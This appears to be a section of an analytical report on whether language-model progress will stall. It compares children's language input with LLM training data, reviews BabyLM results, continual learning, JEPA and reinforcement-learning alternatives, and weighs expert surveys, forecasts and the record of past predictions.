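Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same underlying study to between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. The upper figure looks too high unless it includes a lot of reading, since thirteen years at 7 million words a year is only 91 million.

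At 0.8 words per token, Chinchilla trained on about 1.1 trillion words and Qwen3 on about 29 trillion. The table gives each total as a multiple of the number of words a child hears.

| Child's input | Chinchilla (2022) | Qwen3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million words | 47,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 84 million words | 13,000 | 340,000 |
| 1 billion words | 1,100 | 29,000 |

Published estimates of the data gap between children and language models vary because models are trained on more and more text. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, and Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) puts it at four or five. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives five to six, which was too high for the "trillions of words" it mentions but fits Qwen3. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute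 for Psycholinguistics, calculates that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Even a child who hears 7 million words a year would need about 4 million years to hear as many words as Qwen3's dataset contains.

All these figures compare inputs, so they would measure efficiency only if the child and the model had learned the same things from the same starting point.

### Evolution, the senses and breadth

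Frank lists three possible reasons for the gap: children may start with some concepts already in place, they connect words to what they see and touch, and they learn from people who respond to them.

Evolution could explain why children need less data than language models, but it can't have given them anything like a training dataset. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, Qwen3's training data provided about 18,000 times as much information. The genome does have room for a good learning algorithm and some useful biases, such as the preference for face-like patterns that Transformer describes in babies a few minutes old. So if evolution explains the gap, it does so mostly by supplying a better learning method, which current systems lack according to the methods premise.

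The senses provide a huge amount of data that the word counts leave out. But Mueller and colleagues point out that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so sight can't be essential, though it seems to speed learning up. Children also learn nouns more easily than verbs, and names for concrete things more easily than abstract words, as one would expect if seeing the object helps. Vision can't be the whole explanation, but blind children still touch things, move around and get answers to their questions, so these other kinds of experience may still be part of it.

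A better objection is that Qwen3 has learned more broadly than a child. It can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in many languages, which no twelve-year-old can do. Suppose it had learned as much as 1,000 specialists who had each taken in 100 million words with no overlap. Together they would have needed 100 billion words, and Qwen3 would still have used about 290 times as many. Accounting for breadth could shrink the gap a great deal without closing it, but nobody knows how many specialists it would take to match what a model has learned. A cleaner test is to train a model on the amount of language a child receives and see what it learns.

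### Training on a child's share of words

A group of academic researchers has run the BabyLM challenge every year since 2023. In the main track, called Strict, teams train a model on at most 100 million words, while a smaller track allows 10 million. More than half of the text that the organisers supplied in the first year was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was meant or suitable for children.

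The models do best on grammar. The organisers measure it with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The questions differ slightly between years, so the scores below are only roughly comparable.

| System | Words of training text | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (2024), small track | 10 million | 81.2 |
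| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 100 million | 85 |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 100 million | 86.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.6 trillion | 84 |
| People | n/a | 88.6 |

Llama 2 was trained on about 16,000 times as much text as the 2023 winner and did no better. For this kind of grammar, the large ratios are poor evidence of how much text a model needs. They mostly reflect how much text developers choose to use for other purposes. The winners are also transformers, with a modified architecture and training task, so most of the gap in grammar closed without a fundamentally different kind of model.

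These models relied on heavy repetition. ELC-BERT's developers trained it on the 100 million words more than 450 times, or at least 45 billion words in total, whereas children do not hear the same conversation hundreds of times. From 2025 the organisers allowed roughly ten passes through the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that under this limit no new model in the Strict track beat a retrained GPT-BERT. GPT-BERT averaged 43.5 across language tests and measures of resemblance to people, such as the order in which they learn words, while the best new model averaged 39.0. New methods did better in the small track, where the top score was 42.3 and the best baseline scored 37.4.

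Knowledge of the world is a much bigger problem. Mueller and colleagues tested models on EWoK, where guessing scores 50%. Most models trained on 100 million words scored close to that, and the best scored 58.4%. They offer two possible explanations. The text may not contain the knowledge, which would fit the reply about the senses, since children learn that cups fall and water is wet without being told. Or current architectures may learn grammar more easily than facts about objects.

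Models of this size also can't reliably learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the internal mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twenty times the number of words in the Strict track. A study they chose for an award found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

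Even in grammar, the evidence beyond BLiMP is mixed. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that BabyLM models learn many kinds of constructions, including hard ones. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested sentences like "what did she buy?", where the question word stands for something missing later in the sentence. Their models learned part of the pattern but often failed to extend it to related constructions.

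Giving the models more childlike experience hasn't helped much so far. In 2024 and 2025, no entry in BabyLM's track for text with images beat the organisers' own models. In the 2025 track where a student model learned from a teacher model's feedback, the winner averaged 37.6, well below GPT-BERT's 43.5. For the 2026 round, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues folded both tracks into the text-only ones and kept GPT-BERT as the model to beat (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). These failures don't prove that sight and conversation are unimportant.

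 Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's view of a kitchen, and few teams entered either track.

Recordings of real children give a more natural test. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of video from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, their grammar improved at an acceptable rate, but their knowledge of meaning and the world improved more slowly than that of models trained on synthetic text. Even after pooling such recordings, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) has only 4.67 million words, about a year of a child's input. It also cautions that its models do not represent how children think.

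### Fifty hours and 200 million miles

Driving is another popular comparison. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven about 130,000 times as far, not counting simulation.

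The two numbers measure different things. Waymo's total includes miles driven as a commercial service, which accumulate whether or not the system needs more practice. The relevant figure would be the distance the system had driven when it could first pass a driving test. The learner also already has about sixteen years of practice at seeing, moving and judging distances, much of it spent watching other people drive. The standards differ too, since a new driver only has to satisfy an examiner, while Waymo has to run cars with nobody at the wheel.

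People probably learn to drive from less experience than Waymo's system, but the ratio of 130,000 doesn't measure how much less. We can also infer little about language models from this example, because Waymo's system isn't one. It learns partly from experience, as some critics of language models recommend.

### Learning after release

People retain what they learn at work from one day to the next, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it starts every conversation from the same state. Developers do update their models, but *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) notes that they do so centrally, every few weeks or months. Critics see this as a difference in kind from human learning, since no amount of pretraining can teach a model about a job it hasn't started yet.

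Developers have two substitutes, long context windows and external memory. A long context window lets the model read a large amount of text before it answers, including records of earlier work. External memory is a store of notes or documents that software searches for relevant passages to give the model. Both work well for facts, and in Yang's experiment looking up passages helped more than extra training did. They work less well for skills that come from practice, just as a musician can't learn to play a piece only by keeping notes on rehearsals. The model also has to process the notes again each time it uses them.

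The alternative is continual learning, in which training continues after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites parameters that the model's older abilities depend on. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a system that learns from feedback while in use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow. If this holds for frontier models, making them larger would worsen forgetting. The usual remedies are to mix in older examples or to restrict each update to a small number of added parameters.

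In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another, and tested the earlier facts after each update. This is a small test, since a new employee learns more than twenty facts in a morning. Varied examples of a fact helped the models use it in new questions more than repeating the same wording did, much as in Yang's work. Later updates made the models stop using some facts, but the models sometimes still gave those facts a raised probability, so some of the forgetting may be a failure to retrieve stored facts.

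Developers also have a practical reason to keep the parameters fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is that it voids a model's certification, because safety reviews and test results apply only to the exact model tested. It proposes a method that restricts updates so that the released file never changes, and proves that training can't break the restriction. On this view, developers keep parameters fixed partly for safety and reliability, and not only because the technology is limited. But none of these experiments has produced a model that gets better at a job over months, as a person does.

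### Predicting summaries of the world

LeCun's objection to language models extends beyond memory to how intelligent they can become. He accepts that they are useful and getting better at writing code, but The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He still held that view in July 2026, when he called language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

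He wants AI systems to learn a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and what an action would do to it. His method is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder *E*, turns the visible part of a video, *x*, into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network, the predictor *P*, uses that summary to predict the summary of a hidden part, *y*. In simplified form, training reduces the error

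$$\lVert P(E(x)) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

A JEPA model predicts a summary of the video instead of its pixels. In a video of a car passing a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, so a model that predicts pixels wastes computation on the leaves. A JEPA model can leave them out of the summary and keep the car's position and speed. However, the encoder could give every video the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so training needs an extra rule to prevent this.

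JEPA is designed to ignore the kind of random detail that Finzi and colleagues measured in images. That detail is a problem for a model that has to predict all of it. If JEPA works, it would ease the data limit by making video more useful as training data.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test. According to *World Models* (2026), it learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then recognised the type of motion in short clips 77.3% of the time. After fewer than 62 additional hours of robot video, it could control robot arms without training on the specific task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the robots grasped and moved objects in new surroundings, with people supplying the intermediate goals. The model needed very little robot video, but the million hours before it equal the waking time of about 19 childhoods, counting twelve hours a day up to age 12.

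Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof about a later version, LeJEPA. David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that, under certain conditions, the method recovers the true variables underlying its data, such as an object's position and speed. The variables must follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the data must cover the possible situations evenly. The team tested this with a simulated robot arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the model's summary accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, it never accounted for more than half. Internet video is closer to the second case, because people film what interests them. A large supply of video therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate world model. In a companion paper, the same group found current models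 brittle.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues that the problem is where the data comes from. Text is a record of what other people did and said. He thinks an intelligent system should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions, and continue to do so for as long as it runs.

Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out one way to do this, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how well things will go from each situation *s*. After each step it receives a reward *r*, reaches a new situation *s′* and corrects the old estimate:

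$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here *α* sets the size of the correction and *γ* sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and one move later estimates it at 70%. With *α* at 0.1 and *γ* at 1, it raises the first estimate to 52% without waiting for the game to end. This partly answers Ord's complaint that a long attempt yields only one bit of information, since the learner gets a signal at every step. But those signals are only as good as the learner's own estimates, which still depend on real outcomes.

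A system that learns this way makes its own data, so it is limited by time, money and safety rather than by the supply of human text. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and losing a game does no harm, but a company can't launch a million products to find out which ones sell. World models could help by letting a system try actions in simulation first, and Transformer reports that LeCun's vision includes this kind of learning. The LeJEPA result suggests that world models are hard to combine with learning from rewards, because a system that pursues rewards collects the kind of uneven data from which the model failed to learn the arm's position.

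Sutton's approach also overlaps with current practice. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already trains language models on the results of their own attempts. Unlike in Sutton's approach, this learning stops when the model is released.

### Judging the rivals by results

None of these results shows a rival system matching the leading language models at language, mathematics or programming. V-JEPA 2 performed one task that language models also perform, answering questions about videos, but its developers paired its encoder with a language model to do it. The result shows that the encoder is a useful component for a language model, but it is little evidence that V-JEPA 2 could or couldn't replace one.

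BabyLM offers a fairer comparison because all entrants train on the same amount of text. In 2024, recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, performed about as well as many of the transformers, although transformers had all the top individual scores. In 2025, a diffusion model won the Strict track's prize for language tests with a score of 58.4, but the best GPT-BERT baseline scored 63.0. These results give no evidence that a different architecture closes the gap with children.

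It is too early to count this against LeCun's programme. He left Meta only in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, about a ninth of what OpenAI was expected to spend on computation for research in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the project "starts with fundamental research" and won't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. A lack of early results would also have been a poor reason to abandon neural networks. They went much longer without success, and by 1971 most of the field had given up on them in favour of hand-written rules, but they now underlie every current language model.

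Neglect becomes a weaker excuse for the rival methods as time passes. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and the transformer went from its first paper to GPT-3 in only three years. Many other neglected ideas stayed neglected because they didn't work. A more informative test will be whether a JEPA system, or one that learns from experience, masters something on which language models have stopped improving despite more scale. So far the rivals have mostly shown promise in robotics and video, where language models were never the strongest competitors.

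## What surveys, panels and researchers' forecasts say

Many researchers share LeCun's and Sutton's doubt that current methods lead to human-level intelligence. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

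### The AAAI survey

The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Most (67%) were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and just over half were in North America. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the accompanying report between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, meaning systems that act in the physical world. The 76% is therefore probably a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, although TechSpot reported it as a share of all 475. TechSpot also said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models, which is narrower than "current AI approaches".

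Someone could give the majority answer and still expect rapid progress. They might think that a new approach will arrive in time, or that current systems lack something AGI requires but will keep improving at mathematics and programming. Among those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. A researcher who thinks general intelligence requires a body could still expect a text-only system to prove many theorems.

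The question also doesn't cover speed, cost or data. It is closest to a question about a qualitative ceiling, but AGI is too broad a term to show which abilities the respondents thought current approaches could not produce. It is also unclear what they counted as a current approach, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model while the panel was working.

Answers about particular abilities are more useful. In the AAAI report's section on reasoning, 61.8% of respondents estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to what Marcus argued in 2022. Language models have since written proofs of open problems, but they used Lean, whose checker is a symbolic program. Without a rule for counting techniques, people who accept that estimate and people who reject it can both cite those proofs as support. The report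 also describes most scientists as pessimistic that the problems of factual accuracy and trustworthiness will be solved soon. That expectation is clearer, and it could be correct even if other abilities improved quickly.

### The AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, whose members included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker.

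Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the study's panel concluded that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

This supports the data premise, at least for pretraining, but the panel does not predict a plateau. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all 12 of the panel's takeaways, which begin with the limits on scaling and end with the pace of progress. The panel calls the past five years unprecedented and thinks the next five will be just as surprising if the pace holds, but it takes no position on whether it will.

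Stanford HAI, which also runs AI100, wrote in its AI Index earlier in 2026 that "AI capability is not plateauing. It is accelerating" (quoted in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *AI Progress Is Still Accelerating*). The two reports are compatible because the AI Index describes what models can do, while AI100's warning is about what developers need in order to improve them.

The expected shift to longer reasoning would only partly relieve the cost problem, since it adds computation to every answer. Money could also limit progress before text does. The AI100 panel finds that AI's economic effect does not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and writes that AI "is not yet paying its way". If investors lost patience, developers would have to slow their spending even if they still had data to train on.

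AI100 and AAAI are not fully independent, because Wooldridge also sat on the AAAI panel and Norvig contributed to its chapter on AGI. Hooker had already questioned the value of scale in her essays. METR, whose staff did see internal figures at Anthropic, found no significant bottleneck in data for the following 12 months. New text could still be getting scarce if developers have enough substitutes for another year.

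### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for numerical forecasts, which are easier to check. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past forecasts) expected it in 2047.

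These dates are late partly because the definition is strict. The AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation where AI improves slowly could delay the date by decades. A forecast of 2050 is therefore compatible with fast progress in most fields.

The institute also finds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to discount forecasts that test scores will level off soon. It is weaker evidence that experts' AGI dates are too late, because experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about how long AI will take to learn the hardest occupations.

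### What people who build models expect

In September 2026, Patel asked Beren Millidge, John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill what the most likely technical reason would be, leaving aside wars and bans, if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036.

Millidge thought models might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment, yet never generalise well enough to do as well on other tasks. Difficulty with continual learning would add to the problem. He considered this outcome unlikely because he already sees reinforcement learning generalise in practice.

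Schulman agreed about the most likely reason. He described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, some call it AGI, and after about a month of use it starts to seem dumb. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. O'Neill also pointed to possible limits of current methods.

Millidge and Schulman both described something close to a limit of current methods, as well as a shortage of training environments that resemble real work. Neither mentioned a shortage of human text. Patel had asked them to assume that progress fell short, so they were explaining a possible failure without predicting one.

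In March 2026, Sam Altman said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats the remark as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI. The remark does imply that transformers leave a lot of room for improvement. But the plateau argument depends on that improvement not coming, and Altman was encouraging people to look for it with AI's help.

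Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more confident about the current path. In September 2026, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expects the pace of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors. On that path, he thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023.

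He bases this expectation on internal results, which outsiders cannot check. Companies have also become more secretive. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Data sources and computing resources were among the weak areas. Patel noted that his three guests could talk on the record because they worked at relatively open companies. The people who speak publicly therefore tend to know less about the largest models.

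According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record in November of how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same so that people could judge the pace of progress. Such a record could show whether pretraining is levelling off, though it wouldn't by itself separate the effects of data, computation and better methods. Comparing companies would also require using the same test passages and adjusting for how each company splits text into tokens.

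Pachocki has a commercial interest in confidence about OpenAI's future, but in the same essay he called for extreme caution and for interventions beyond what OpenAI can do alone. Some critics think companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem more significant. The AAAI panel mentions this suspicion but wonders whether a company benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity. Sceptics have interests too. Sutskever and LeCun both run companies that are betting on new methods, and academics, who made up two thirds of AAAI's respondents, have less access to the hardware that scaling requires.

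Some of the disagreement is over what "scaling" means. The AI100 panel treats longer reasoning as a shift away from scaling, whereas Pachocki describes his team's work as learning to scale the training of reasoning models. They could agree on how developers built the models of 2026 and still disagree about whether scaling had reached its limits.

### How past predictions turned out

The table lists well-known predictions since 2022 and how they stood in early December 2026.

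| Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is perhaps already approaching diminishing returns | Wrong for test scores, which rose faster from 2024 |
| September 2022 | Nardo: developers reach an assumed cap of 3.2 trillion tokens by May 2025 | Right about demand, wrong about the cap |
| 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues: high-quality text runs out before 2026 | Wrong about the usable supply |
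| 2023 | Amodei: 10% chance that a data shortage stalls scaling | No general stall so far |
| November 2024 | Altman: "There is no wall" | Right so far for test scores |
| December 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining as we know it will end | Partly right, since post-training grew in importance but pretraining kept improving |
| 2024 | Villalobos and colleagues: demand for text catches up with supply between 2026 and 2032 | Undecided |
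| November 2025 | Ord: one or two more jumps in reasoning before the cost is prohibitive | Undecided, with about one jump since |
| 2026 | Epoch AI's trend line: an ECI of 165.3 in early September | Close, at 167 |
| October 2026 | METR: no significant bottleneck to progress for 12 months | Due in October 2027 |

Both failed forecasts of a text shortage underestimated the supply, and the 2024 forecast could turn out to have done the same.

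Amodei's estimate has held up, but a single outcome is weak evidence that 10% was the right probability. Someone who had put the chance of a stall at 40% would also have expected none. The estimate has no clear deadline, and the central projected date for running out of text is still more than a year away.

Optimists have forecast test scores more accurately, but they had the easier task, because a prediction that a rising trend will continue is right every year until the trend stops. Their record is good evidence against predictions of a plateau in 2022 or 2024, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when the supply of text may be different.

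Famous predictions are also a biased sample. People remember "There is no wall" partly because scores then rose, and they have forgotten many confident forecasts on both sides. The AI100 panel judges that few people five years ago predicted where AI would be today. This is a reason to be wary of expert forecasts in either direction, although the largest recent errors in benchmark forecasts underestimated progress.

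Even a prediction with a clear number can be hard to score. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. But OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, and that many of the hardest problems had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A nearly perfect score may therefore partly reflect memory of the expected answers, and a forecaster who predicted the jump may not deserve full credit.
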